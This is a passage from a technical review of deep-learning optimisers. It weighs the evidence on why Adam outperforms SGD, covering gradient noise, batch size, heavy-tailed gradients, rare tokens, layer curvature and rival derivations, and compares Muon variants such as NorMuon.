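The main competitor is NorMuon, which Li and colleagues designed without a probability model. They noticed that after Muon's polar step some rows of the update are much larger than others, so some neurons learn disproportionately fast. NorMuon keeps a running mean square for each row of the orthogonalised update and divides the row by the square root of that value. On a model with 1.1 billion parameters, NorMuon reached Adam's final loss in 21.7% fewer steps than Adam, and Muon did so in 10.4% fewer. On a model with 5.4 billion parameters, the reductions were 13.9% and 6.1%.

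Parshakova and colleagues compared the three methods on two datasets and four batch sizes. Each GPT-small entry is the mean validation loss over three seeds, and each GPT-medium entry is the loss from one seed.

| Model and dataset | Batch size | MND-Muon | Muon | NorMuon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-small, FineWeb | 32 | 4.165 | 4.343 | 3.492 |
| | 64 | 3.368 | 3.409 | 3.362 |
| | 128 | 3.338 | 3.354 | 3.340 |
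| | 512 | 3.329 | 3.336 | 3.327 |
| GPT-small, SlimPajama | 32 | 3.151 | 3.234 | 3.162 |
| | 64 | 3.090 | 3.135 | 3.109 |
| | 128 | 3.066 | 3.090 | 3.070 |
| | 512 | 3.068 | 3.083 | 3.071 |
| GPT-medium, FineWeb | 768 | 3.014 | 3.017 | 3.007 |

MND-Muon beat Muon in 21 of the 24 paired GPT-small runs, and NorMuon beat it in 22. NorMuon had the lowest mean on FineWeb at batch sizes 32, 64 and 512, and on GPT-medium. MND-Muon had the lowest mean on FineWeb at batch size 128 and in every SlimPajama setting. The large numbers in the first row come from one failed run each for MND-Muon and Muon, while NorMuon had no failed runs in that row.

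MND-Muon's clearest advantage is that it works across a wide range of learning rates. On GPT-medium, its loss stayed between 3.014 and 3.016 for rates from 0.02 to 0.06, and was still 3.024 at 0.09. NorMuon's loss at 0.09 was 6.071, and Muon's was already 6.295 at 0.045. These results are from a single seed.

MND-Muon and NorMuon both gain more over Muon at smaller batch sizes, where gradients are noisier. We would expect this if MND-Muon works by adjusting for noise, but NorMuon shows the same pattern without estimating the gradient's noise. Li and colleagues also tested a version that rescales rows before the polar step, as MND-Muon does. It improved on Muon but did slightly worse than rescaling afterwards.

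### Prediction or fit

The statistical framework came after Adam, Shampoo and Muon, the optimisers it explains, and Parshakova and colleagues chose a different unknown for Muon than for the other two. They call their case for whitening mostly empirical, so they have to rely on the good results to support the framework as well as the methods.

The framework's new recommendations are a fairer test of it, and their results were mixed. Centring the gradients made almost no difference. Full row and column covariances made things worse, though perhaps only because of the arithmetic. Whitening before the polar step improved on Muon fairly reliably, which is the best evidence that the framework is predictive. But other researchers reached similar designs without it. Mousse, a concurrent method, also whitens before the polar step, based on a geometric limit on the update, and Muon² rescales each entry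 beforehand to make the polar computation easier. The improvement is therefore not specific evidence for the probability model, and NorMuon, which has no such model, performed about as well.

The Gaussian assumption is another weakness, and it matters more for Muon than for Adam. Adam's averages match the first two moments of the gradient whatever its distribution, whereas Muon's momentum average appears only because the Gaussian log-likelihood is linear in $G$ once the size of $D$ is fixed. Parshakova and colleagues acknowledge that heavy-tailed noise is more realistic for language models. With such noise, the log-likelihood would no longer be linear in $G$, and the posterior mode would generally not be the polar factor of a running average. They leave open which optimiser would then replace Muon.

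## Is gradient noise the reason Adam works?

On both the whitening and sign-confidence accounts, Adam works well because it takes small steps where gradients are noisy and larger ones where they are reliable. If that explains Adam's lead over SGD, the lead should shrink as larger batches reduce the noise, and vanish when every step uses the whole dataset. It should widen when the noise has frequent extreme values, because a single outlier can push SGD far off course, whereas Adam's division limits how far a weight moves.

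### Training without sampling noise

Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, compared SGD and Adam on two image-classification tasks and three language tasks. The language models were a small transformer, the larger Transformer-XL, and a pre-trained model fine-tuned to answer questions. They used four batch sizes, each about four times the last, and then the full dataset, which removed the gradient noise. For every batch size they tuned a constant step size separately, ran each optimiser with and without momentum, and used three random seeds. They compared training loss because their question was about optimisation, not generalisation.

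Adam's lead over SGD persisted at full batch. On the language tasks, its lead after similar numbers of steps grew with batch size. SGD made almost the same progress per step at most batch sizes, so less gradient noise barely helped it, while Adam reached the same loss in fewer steps with larger batches. Momentum mattered more at full batch, but Adam without momentum still beat SGD with momentum on the language tasks. Turning off dropout, the other source of randomness in the transformers, did not change these trends.

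This is strong evidence against noise as the main cause, but full-batch steps take a lot of computation, so those runs were short and may reflect only the beginning of training. A warm-up or a decaying step size might also have helped SGD. The trend was less clear on images, where a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 benefited from larger batches as much with SGD as with Adam. Kunstner and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics of the batch, caused this.

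### Small batches

Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, found that SGD falls furthest behind Adam with large batches. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, in sequences of 512 tokens, and tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimisers. If noise were the reason for Adam's lead, SGD should do worst with small batches, where gradients are noisiest.

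| Batch size (sequences) | Steps | Adam perplexity | SGD perplexity | SGD's loss above Adam's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | about 40,000 | 28.77 | 30.76 | 0.07 |
| 256 | about 10,000 | 28.20 | 33.08 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 | about 2,500 | 29.36 | 65.94 | 0.81 |

With a fixed number of tokens, larger batches also mean fewer steps, which could hurt SGD for reasons unrelated to noise. Srećković and colleagues therefore compared batch sizes at equal numbers of steps in a second set of experiments. The gap between SGD and Adam still grew with batch size, but it shrank as training went on, so SGD seems to train slowly at large batches rather than fail to train. In long runs with batches of 8 and 16 sequences, SGD finished ahead of Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

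Adam's settings probably contributed to those two wins. The runs used decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95, and 0.95 gives the average of squared gradients a very short memory when batches are small. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping that memory constant in tokens by changing the rate from $\beta_2$ to $\beta_2^{B'/B}$ when the batch size changes from $B$ to $B'$. With this rule, batches of 16 and 32 matched larger ones in a setup where they had previously looked worse.

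Marek and colleagues also trained with plain SGD (no momentum) on one sequence per batch. In a full search over settings for a 30-million-parameter model, all the optimisers did best at the smallest batch size, where they reached similar losses. At 1.3 billion parameters, SGD with a batch size of one matched AdamW with a batch size of 512, but the researchers hadn't retuned that AdamW baseline, and Adam with a batch size of one beat it. On a 124-million-parameter model with tuned learning rates, SGD did slightly worse than Adam. The safest reading of both papers is that small batches nearly eliminate Adam's lead over SGD, and that tuning determines which finishes ahead.

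The pattern mostly holds beyond text. In most of their experiments on language, images, genomes and molecular graphs, Zhang and colleagues found that SGD did better at small batch sizes and Adam at large ones. But a transformer trained on human DNA did better with Adam even at a batch size of one, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of photographs with about 19,000 labels, did better with SGD even at 65,536.

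They also reversed the ranking while keeping the batch size at 1,024. Starting from that ResNet-50, they replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation, changed the activation function from ReLU to GELU, and used depthwise convolutions. SGD's final loss went from 13% below Adam's to 12% above it. This rules out batch size as a complete explanation, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because changing the architecture may also change the noise.

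### Why SGD falls behind at large batches

Larger batches let a sign-based method move faster. Suppose the gradient of a single example has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ for some weight, with Gaussian noise. The sign of a gradient averaged over $B$ examples then has the expected value

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{sign}(g)] = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{B}{2}}\,\frac{\mu}{s}\right)$$

This is the sign-confidence function that Balles and Hennig derived as a damping factor. Here it arises from averaging, because wrong signs cancel right ones. With $\mu/s = 0.01$, the average step is 0.064 times the learning rate at $B = 64$ and 0.251 times at $B = 1{,}024$. A batch sixteen times as large therefore gives nearly four times as much progress per step, though the gain shrinks as the function approaches one. SGD's average step is proportional to $\mu$ and doesn't depend on batch size. Srećković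 and colleagues use this result, from earlier work by Compagnoni and colleagues, to explain why Adam benefits from large batches and SGD doesn't.

The calculation holds the learning rate fixed, whereas the experiments tuned it. In the 160-million-parameter runs, SGD couldn't make up the difference with a higher learning rate, though in principle larger batches could allow one because they reduce gradient noise. SGD's best learning rate was 0.5 at both the smallest and largest batch sizes, while Adam's rose from 0.001 to 0.005.

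Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, studied what limits SGD's learning rate. They measured the factor by which each optimiser multiplies its averaged gradient, which is the learning rate for SGD and $\alpha/(\sqrt v+\varepsilon)$ for Adam. In a 130-million-parameter model with batches of half a million tokens, Adam's factor was 100 to 10,000 times as large as SGD's. Gradients become very small with large batches, partly because averaging removes noise, so the weights need a large multiplier to move much. Adam's multiplier grows automatically as $v$ falls. SGD diverged at learning rates above 0.5, which the researchers attribute to sudden spikes in the gradients of individual layers and to very uneven gradients across tokens in the output layer.

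They then clipped the gradients in ways that target those two problems, which allowed learning rates of 100 to 300. For a model with 1 billion parameters and batches of a million tokens, SGD's excess validation loss fell from more than 50% to about 3.5%. Clipping therefore closed most of the gap at that scale without estimating each weight's noise.

The direction of the step matters as well as its size. Srećković and colleagues combined the direction of Adam's update with the length of SGD's, and vice versa, at a batch size of 1,024. The first combination performed about as well as Adam, and the second performed like SGD. Clipping the largest 10% of momentum coordinates narrowed the gap between SGD and Adam but didn't close it. Clipping changes the direction of the step whenever it shrinks some parts of the gradient more than others, so the two studies are compatible if targeted clipping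 works partly through that change.

Zhang and colleagues offer a theory in which noise puts sign-based updates at a disadvantage. They compare upper bounds on the error of signed momentum, which stands in for Adam, and of SGD with its gradient scaled to unit length. The noise constant in the bound for signed momentum is larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of weights. The shape of the loss can compensate for this. For a quadratic with independent coordinates, let $r$ be the sum of the curvatures divided by the largest one. If $r$ is below $d^{1/3}$, signed momentum has the better bound for large enough batches, because it loses less from taking fewer steps. With a million weights, the threshold is 100, so a few steep directions must account for much of the total curvature. A comparison of upper bounds can't prove which method is faster, but this one reproduces the crossover,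 and Adam's advantage in it comes from the shape of the loss.

### What the variance estimate contains at full batch

Defenders of the noise explanation have a reply. Adam's variance is taken across steps, and the true gradient moves between steps, so the variance doesn't vanish when the sampling noise does. Let $G_t$ be the full-data gradient at step $t$ and $\bar G$ its running average. If the sampling noise is independent with variance $s^2/B$, and the average has a long history behind it, then

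$$\mathbb E[v] = \bar G^2 + \text{(variation of } G \text{ around } \bar G) + \frac{s^2}{B}$$

Only the last term depends directly on the batch size. The table shows a hypothetical weight with $\bar G^2 = 0.1$, variation over time of 0.1 and $s^2 = 100$.

| Batch size | Squared mean | Variation over time | Sampling noise | $\bar G/\sqrt v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.29 |
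| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.71 |

Without the variation over time, the last column would approach one and Adam would become a sign method. But Adam still takes smaller steps for weights whose gradient keeps changing. The clearest case is a weight that jumps back and forth across a minimum, and whose exact gradient alternates between $+1$ and $-1$. At a shared decay rate of 0.9, $m$ alternates between about $+0.05$ and $-0.05$ while $v$ stays at one, so Adam moves the weight by about 5% of the learning rate. Signum uses only the sign of the same $m$, so it takes full steps.

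This gives Adam's variance a useful role at full batch, but it changes the claim. The original idea concerned uncertainty about the current gradient. At full batch that gradient is known exactly, and the uncertainty is about how long it will remain a good guide. A Kalman filter averages over a longer period when sampling noise makes each new observation less reliable, but relies more on the newest observation when movement in the gradient makes old ones less reliable. With no sampling noise, it uses only the newest observation. The Gaussian objective $J$ has a single variance and a fixed decay rate, so it can't distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. By the sign-confidence argument, too, an exactly known gradient would justify a full step.

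The reply also doesn't explain Adam's lead over SGD. In the full-batch experiments, Kunstner and colleagues tested descent along the sign of the gradient, with momentum, which doesn't track how much the gradient varies over time. This method closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam, and on some problems it beat Adam. ZEMA is further evidence, since it roughly matches AdamW using only the noise within each batch.

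We could measure how much each part contributes by splitting each batch in half and computing the gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ on the two halves. The expected value of $(g_A-g_B)^2/4$ is $s^2/B$, so a running average of it estimates the sampling noise alone. The rest of $v - m^2$, after allowing for the small amount of noise in $m$, is movement. An optimiser could then damp its steps using one part or the other, which would test the two explanations separately at ordinary batch sizes.

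### From SGD to Signum, and from Signum to Adam

Adam's lead over SGD is the sum of Signum's lead over SGD and Adam's lead over Signum (sign descent with momentum). In the experiments by Kunstner and colleagues, sign descent went from the worst method at small batch sizes, sometimes below plain SGD, to nearly the best at full batch. Noise therefore shrinks Signum's lead over SGD and widens Adam's lead over Signum. Comparing Adam directly with SGD combines these opposing effects, which is why the comparison looks so bad for the noise explanation.

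At ordinary batch sizes, the first lead is much larger, and it made up 96% of the perplexity gap in Orvieto and Gower's 160-million-parameter runs. Even so, Adam needed only three quarters of the training budget to match Signum's result. Orvieto (2026) concludes in the lecture slides *Training LLMs* that Adam is slightly better but the sign is enough. A variance-based account can therefore explain at most the smaller part of the gap.

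The evidence is better for that smaller part. The second-moment average helps more when the gradients are noisier. In the same 160-million-parameter comparison, SignSGD and RMSprop both process each noisy gradient without averaging it first. SignSGD, which takes the sign of each gradient, reached a perplexity of 36.78, against 27.04 for RMSprop. That is a difference of 0.31 in loss, five times the 0.06 between Adam and Signum, which both average the gradients first.

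*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) provides a more direct test, comparing eleven optimisers over 2,900 trained models. In models with 124 million parameters, Signum and Lion (a related sign method) did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens. Both improved greatly at 131,000 tokens, and at 262,000 Signum performed about as well as AdamW. Semenov and colleagues attribute the poor results with small batches to the sign's sensitivity to noise.

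Rare words show how this could happen. Suppose a weight for one such word receives a nonzero gradient once every hundred steps. After each gradient, $m$ decays but keeps its sign, so Signum takes a hundred full steps in response to that one gradient. Adam with both decay rates at 0.9 moves the weight only about six times the learning rate in total, as in the earlier example of a single large gradient. Larger batches are more likely to contain the word, so the difference shrinks. If the noise were Gaussian and equally strong everywhere, Signum's disadvantage would be much smaller, since its random signs already reduce its average movement and a lower learning rate can reduce it further.

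Gradient noise explains Signum's deficit less well in larger models. Semenov and colleagues found that Signum and Lion fell well behind AdamW at 720 million parameters and a million tokens per batch, even though sign methods should do best with large batches. Signum also clearly trailed Adam in Orvieto and Gower's runs with batches of 524,000 tokens, twice the size at which the smaller benchmark model showed no difference. Sequence length may matter, since the benchmark used 512 tokens and Orvieto and Gower used 2,048. When they shortened theirs to 512, Adam's lead fell from 1.37 to 0.7 perplexity points. Learning rates may matter too, since sign methods needed lower ones as models grew, and they diverged at rates that suited other optimisers. Variance adaptation is therefore a good explanation for why sign methods do poorly with small batches, but something else must contribute with large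 ones.

### Heavy-tailed gradients

The analysis so far assumes Gaussian noise, but gradients in language models often have heavier tails. In 2020, Jingzhao Zhang and co-workers observed that Adam's advantage was largest on language tasks, where extreme gradient errors were also most common, and proposed that these errors explain the advantage. Kunstner and colleagues reproduced the observation, finding that the size of the error was close to Gaussian on image tasks but closer to an α-stable distribution, which has infinite variance unless it is Gaussian, on language tasks. They measured the error of the whole gradient at initialisation, so their result provides little evidence about individual weights later in training.

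The experiments on batch size count against the idea that Adam outperforms SGD because gradient noise is heavy-tailed. The tails are heaviest with small batches, where SGD does relatively well, and there is no gradient noise at full batch, where SGD does worst compared with Adam. Kunstner and colleagues accept that a heavy-tailed distribution may still describe the noise at small batch sizes better than a Gaussian does.

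Adam limits the effect of outliers fairly well without modelling them. If a weight with $m = 0$, $v = 1$ and both decay rates at 0.95 receives a gradient of 100, the mean jumps to 5 and $v$ to about 501, so the step is 0.22 times the learning rate. In total, the outlier moves the weight by roughly nine learning rates, whereas SGD with momentum would move it by a hundred. However, Adam's response to ordinary gradients is up to 22 times weaker until $v$ recovers, which takes more than a hundred steps.

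Clipping can give SGD similar protection. For linear regression with heavy-tailed noise, *To Clip or not to Clip* (2024) shows that SGD with clipping converges while plain SGD does not. Clipping also shrinks the useful part of the gradient, so it helps only if it shrinks the noise by a larger proportion.

The Gaussian assumption affects the size of Adam's steps more than its averages. Suppose the noise follows a Laplace distribution with standard deviation 1 and the mean gradient is 0.2. The sign of a sampled gradient is then right 62% of the time, which justifies a damping factor of 0.25. The Gaussian formula gives 0.16 and Adam's gives 0.20, so both shrink the step too much, because occasional extreme values inflate the standard deviation without making the typical sign much less reliable. Dadsetan and colleagues suggest a Student-t version of the conversion as future work. Batch size has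 the same qualitative effect under Student-t noise, as Srećković and colleagues point out, because averaging still makes the sign more reliable.

### Replacing the Gaussian

We can also change the likelihood in the objective $J$. A Student-t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom has heavier tails than a Gaussian, especially for small $\nu$. If we put it in the likelihood term and keep the Gaussian KL penalty, the stationarity condition for the mean becomes

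$$m = \frac{\lambda\, m_{\text{old}} + \omega\, g}{\lambda+\omega}, \qquad \omega = \frac{\nu+1}{\nu + (g-m)^2/\sigma^2}$$

This is momentum with a variable weight on the new gradient. As $\nu$ grows, $\omega$ approaches one and the update becomes ordinary momentum. The weight depends on the new mean, so a practical method would calculate it from the old estimates. In the running example ($m_{\text{old}} = 0.5$, $\sigma^2_{\text{old}} = 1$, $\beta = 0.9$) with $\nu = 5$, a gradient of 2 moves the mean to 0.63, close to the Gaussian result of 0.65. A gradient of 10 moves it only to 0.57, while the Gaussian result is 1.45.

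*TAdam* (2020) modifies Adam using robust estimates based on the Student-t distribution, and reports better robustness to noise than Adam in regression, classification and reinforcement learning experiments. It was motivated by data with wrong labels and robots with inaccurate sensors and motors. In those settings an outlier is usually a mistake, so it is unclear from these results whether the same treatment would help a language model.

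A Laplace likelihood with a fixed scale leads to the median instead. Minimising $|g-m| + (m-m_{\text{old}})^2/(2\tau)$ gives

$$m = m_{\text{old}} + \mathrm{clip}(g-m_{\text{old}},\, -\tau,\, \tau)$$

so the estimate moves towards the new gradient by at most $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.1$, gradients of 2 and 10 both move the mean from 0.5 to 0.6. Over many steps with a small $\tau$, upward and downward moves balance when half the gradients lie on each side, which makes $m$ an estimate of the median. The connection gives *SGD with Clipping is Secretly Estimating the Median Gradient* (2024) its title. That paper also shows that the sample median of several noisy gradients equals the true gradient plus the median of the noise, coordinate by coordinate. If the noise is symmetric, the second part averages to zero and the estimate is unbiased.

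When gradient noise is skewed, the median can be a bad estimate of the mean. In the example from Hinton's lecture, one large negative gradient cancels nine small positive ones, so the mean is zero but the median is $+0.1$, and a method that follows the median keeps moving the weight in one direction. Student-t weights cause a smaller error of the same kind. Starting from the correct mean and standard deviation, one round of reweighting with $\nu = 5$ gives an average of 0.06. Language data may well produce gradients like these, because a rare word contributes nothing to most batches and a large gradient to a few. An estimator that treats those large gradients as outliers would discard most of the information about the word.

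## Rival derivations and what a derivation can explain

To conclude that Adam trains networks well because it is a Bayesian filter, we need four claims:

1. Adam's running averages solve an inference problem.
2. The probability model in that problem describes real gradients reasonably well.
3. Adam's step makes good use of the estimates.
4. This use of the estimates causes Adam's advantage over SGD.

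The algebra establishes only claim 1, which holds for any sequence of numbers. If an optimiser with equal decay rates added $m/\sqrt v$ to the weights instead of subtracting it, it would increase the loss, but its averages would still minimise the Gaussian objective $J$ at every step.

In one real case, Zhang and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 18 million parameters for one epoch on ImageNet-21K. They used equal decay rates, so Adam's averages were exactly a mean and a variance, yet SGD finished with a loss about 12% lower than Adam's. The other three claims need separate evidence, which is mixed so far. The Gaussian model leaves out how training itself changes the gradient, $J$ doesn't determine the step, and the full-batch experiments show that Adam's lead over SGD doesn't require sampling noise.

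Claim 1 also loses some of its force because other derivations reach Adam, or something close to it, without any probability model.

### Steepest descent under a maximum norm

Ordinary gradient descent minimises a linear approximation to the loss plus a penalty on the squared length of the weight change $\Delta$. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, measure the change differently, by the largest change in any single weight, $\|\Delta\|_\infty$. The solution is then a sign step:

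$$\arg\min_{\Delta}\Big[g^\top\Delta + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|\Delta\|_\infty^2\Big] = -\frac{\|g\|_1}{\kappa}\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

Here the constant $\kappa$ describes how sharply the loss curves, and $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The maximum-norm penalty depends only on the largest change, so once one weight moves by $r$, all the others can move by $r$ without increasing the penalty. Moving every weight by $r$ against its gradient lowers the linear term by $r\|g\|_1$ and adds a penalty of $\kappa r^2/2$, so the best choice is $r = \|g\|_1/\kappa$. For $g = (3, -0.1)$ and $\kappa = 1$, the Euclidean penalty gives a step of $(-3, 0.1)$ and the maximum norm gives $(-3.1, 3.1)$.

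Adam reduces to this formula only when both decay rates are set to zero. The derivation therefore omits the averages, which are the only part that the Gaussian objective explains. This is a large omission, since sign descent without averaging did far worse than Adam in Orvieto and Gower's experiments. Bernstein and Newhouse suggest that averaging makes the method more robust to batch noise, but they regard its precise role as an open problem.

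Another difficulty is that the derived update depends on the choice of norm. The Euclidean norm gives SGD, the maximum norm gives sign descent, and the spectral norm (a matrix's largest singular value) gives the polar factor that Muon uses. Bernstein and Newhouse call the choices behind existing optimisers "somewhat arbitrary". They doubt that the largest change in a single weight matters to a network at all, but point out that it happens to equal a norm that takes the layer structure into account. For each weight matrix, this norm is the largest change in any output when the absolute values of the inputs sum to one. The overall norm is the largest of these values across layers.

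For the spectral norm they have a better argument. Take a linear layer $W$ with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, trained on squared error averaged over the outputs, with every input vector scaled to length $\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$. Then

$$\mathcal L(W+\Delta) \le \mathcal L(W) + \langle\nabla\mathcal L(W),\Delta\rangle + \frac{d_{\text{in}}}{2\,d_{\text{out}}}\,\|\Delta\|_{\text{spectral}}^2$$

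so minimising the right-hand side can't increase the loss. The bound connects the step to the loss, and the Gaussian objective has no equivalent of it. However, it covers a linear model, and it supports the spectral norm, not the one that leads to Adam.

### Follow-the-regularised-leader

Ahn, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam optimizer via Online Learning of Updates*, recover both averages and the step. They treat training as a repeated game in which a learner chooses an update $\Delta_t$ for one weight and then receives the loss $g_{t+1}\Delta_t$, which is roughly how much that update changed the training loss. Follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) chooses the update that would have done best on all past gradients, with a penalty for large updates:

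$$\Delta_t = \arg\min_x\Big[\frac{x^2}{2\eta_t} + \sum_{s=1}^t g_s\,x\Big] = -\eta_t\sum_{s=1}^t g_s$$

The square root comes from the choice of $\eta_t$. A standard bound limits the learner's regret, its total loss minus that of a fixed alternative $u$, to $u^2/(2\eta) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\sum g_s^2$ for constant $\eta$. The bound is smallest at $\eta = |u|/\sqrt{\sum g_s^2}$. A learner that sets $\eta_t$ to a constant $\alpha$ divided by the root of the sum so far therefore balances the two terms without knowing the gradients in advance. Reducing the weight of older gradients by a factor $\beta$ per step then gives

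$$\Delta_t = -\alpha\,\frac{\sum_s \beta^{t-s} g_s}{\sqrt{\sum_s (\beta^{t-s} g_s)^2}}$$

which is Adam's step, up to a constant factor and the usual small corrections. No noise model is involved, and the root is there to limit the worst case.

Discounting matters because the best direction changes during training. Ahn and colleagues measure performance by dynamic regret, which compares the learner with a sequence of alternatives $u_t$ that may change over time. In their two-dimensional example, the alternatives hardly change, but any learner that uses only the latest gradient has regret of at least $T-3$ after $T$ steps, and undiscounted FTRL has at least $(T-3)/2$. With discounting, regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. If the optimiser evaluates each gradient at a random point along the latest update, the expected change in the training loss equals the expected total loss of the alternatives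 plus the regret, so less regret means a lower expected training loss. This helps explain why the optimiser uses the averages, which $J$ leaves open.

Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the construction fixes the gradients beforehand, whereas in training the gradients depend on the optimiser's steps. They also trained a simple classifier with 100 weights in which each example affects only one weight. SGD was slow because each weight rarely received a gradient. Undiscounted FTRL kept pushing weights in the old direction after they had passed their best values, and Adam avoided both problems.

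The theory is less successful at explaining why Adam beats SGD with momentum, which also corresponds to an online learner, online gradient descent. If updates are limited in size and the learning rate is well chosen, that learner's regret against alternatives that change by a fixed total amount grows like $\sqrt T$, a better guarantee than Adam's $T^{2/3}$. In this framework, Adam's advantage is that it adapts to the scale of each weight's gradients without separate tuning.

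The discounted formula also implies a different relation between the decay rates from the Gaussian model. Squaring $\beta^{t-s}g_s$ discounts squared gradients by $\beta^2$ per step, so in Adam's usual notation $\beta_2 = \beta_1^2$. For $\beta_1 = 0.95$, this gives $\beta_2 = 0.9025$, while the Gaussian model requires 0.95. FTRL with a suitable step size can reproduce any pair of rates, but the regret guarantees cover only $\beta_2 = \beta_1^2$. Orvieto and Gower found that the best $\beta_2$ was usually close to $\beta_1$, which mildly favours the Gaussian model, although the setting covered by a worst-case guarantee need not be the best one for a particular network.

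### Curvature that differs between layers

Other researchers look for the cause in the loss function. One proposal is that a transformer's loss curves much more sharply in some groups of weights than in others. SGD's single learning rate has to be small enough for the sharpest group, so the others move slowly.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the important layers by training a 50-million-parameter language model with Adam on some layers and SGD on the rest. They tuned the learning rate and momentum for every combination.

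| Layers trained with Adam | Training loss | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.995 | 0% |
| Normalisation | 3.962 | 11% |
| Embedding | 3.891 | 33% |
| Output head | 3.780 | 69% |
| Normalisation, embedding and head | 3.719 | 88% |
| All | 3.683 | 100% |

Using Adam on the output head alone gives more than two thirds of its advantage over SGD. Softmax attention isn't necessary for the advantage. When gated convolutions replaced it, SGD's loss was about 10% above Adam's, compared with 8% in the original model.

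Differences between layers don't guarantee that Adam will do better than SGD, because the vision transformer that did better with SGD also has an embedding, attention, normalisation layers and a head. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of error bounds is consistent with this. Suppose the $j$-th largest curvature is proportional to $j^{-p}$. With many weights, the bounds favour SGD if $p$ is below 2/3, where the curvatures are relatively similar. If $p$ is larger, sign-based updates can do better, depending on the noise and the batch size.

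The blocks also interact. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, estimated how much different weights contribute to the change in one weight's gradient when all the weights move slightly. In GPT-2, the Hessian entries that link weights in different layers are individually small but so numerous that together they had the largest effect. For random movements, they contributed about five times as much as the entries for weights leading to the same output neuron. A theory that treats blocks as independent therefore omits most of this change, although the blocks may still differ greatly in scale.

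The gradient model contains no curvature, so it doesn't bear on this explanation unless gradient statistics track curvature. Aitchison's filter over the weights is a closer match because its observation model includes curvature explicitly. But when drift is constant, the curvature cancels out of the final step and the noise level remains.

### Rare tokens

The output head has a separate row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, which suggests another explanation for the results in the table. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues argue in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) that SGD learns rare tokens too slowly. This matters because rare tokens together make up much of a text. If the $k$-th most common of 50,000 tokens has a frequency proportional to $1/k$, tokens outside the top 100 make up more than half of the text.

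Their simplest model gives each token $k$ one weight with loss $\tfrac12 w_k^2$ and averages the losses using the token frequencies $\pi_k$. After $t$ steps of gradient descent,

$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}$$

A learning rate of $1/\pi_1$ fits the most common token in a single step. For a token a thousand times rarer, the same rate removes 0.1% of the error per step, so halving the error takes 693 steps. Sign descent moves both tokens' weights equally fast.

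To show that imbalance can cause the gap, they altered MNIST, on which gradient descent and Adam both normally reach zero loss. They kept the ten digits, with about 5,000 images each, and added roughly 10,000 new classes with five images each by copying digits and stamping a barcode in the corner of each copy. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the half of the data from the new classes, while Adam made progress on both halves. Every step used the full dataset, so there was no sampling noise.

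Later experiments show that imbalance is neither necessary nor sufficient for Adam to outperform SGD. Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on human DNA one letter at a time, which gives a vocabulary of five tokens with nearly uniform frequencies, and SGD's loss was still about 11% above Adam's. When they repeated an experiment on an imbalanced version of ImageNet with a modernised vision transformer and gradient clipping, the difference in loss between the two optimisers fell from 0.183 to 0.012. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues had not claimed that imbalance was the only cause, and their paper describes imbalanced datasets that gradient descent fits quickly.

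A short calculation shows how this explanation relates to the gradient model. Suppose a weight receives a gradient $G$ from each occurrence of its token, which has frequency $\pi$, and zero otherwise. In a batch of $B$ independent tokens, the average gradient has mean $\pi G$ and variance of about $\pi G^2/B$. Adam's typical step, as a fraction of the learning rate, is then

$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{\pi^2 + \pi/B}} = \sqrt{\frac{\pi B}{1+\pi B}}$$

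If one token makes up 1% of the text and another is a thousand times rarer, SGD moves the first token's weight 1,000 times as far per step as the second's. Adam moves it 9.6 times as far with batches of 1,000 tokens, and only 1.4 times as far with batches of 100,000. This narrowing fits the finding that Adam's advantage over SGD grows with batch size.

The squared signal-to-noise ratio here is $\pi B$, so the formula is exactly Adam's damping of uncertain gradients. But the damping *reduces* steps for rare tokens. What helps them is that the division removes the gradient's overall scale, which sign descent does as well. The rare-token explanation is therefore compatible with the Gaussian model, but it attributes Adam's lead over SGD to scale invariance, with the estimate of uncertainty partly working against it. (That estimate may still be useful for the smaller difference between Adam and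 Signum, which overreacts to isolated gradients.)

### Rotated coordinates

Adam treats each weight separately, so its update depends on the choice of coordinates in weight space. For a gradient of $(3, 1)$, a sign step is proportional to $(1, 1)$. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, take the sign there and rotate back, the step is proportional to $(1, 0)$. SGD would take the same step either way.

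Zhang, Maes and colleagues tested how much this matters by rotating each gradient, letting Adam compute its update in the new coordinates, and rotating the update back. A random rotation of all the weights together slowed the training of GPT-2 by 16% and a small vision transformer by 96%, but had little effect on a ResNet-50. Rotating only within each layer slowed training less, and rotating only among the weights leading to the same output neuron didn't slow it at all. Some rotations helped. GPT-2 trained faster than with ordinary Adam when they took the coordinates from the singular vectors of each layer's gradient and recomputed them every 250 steps.

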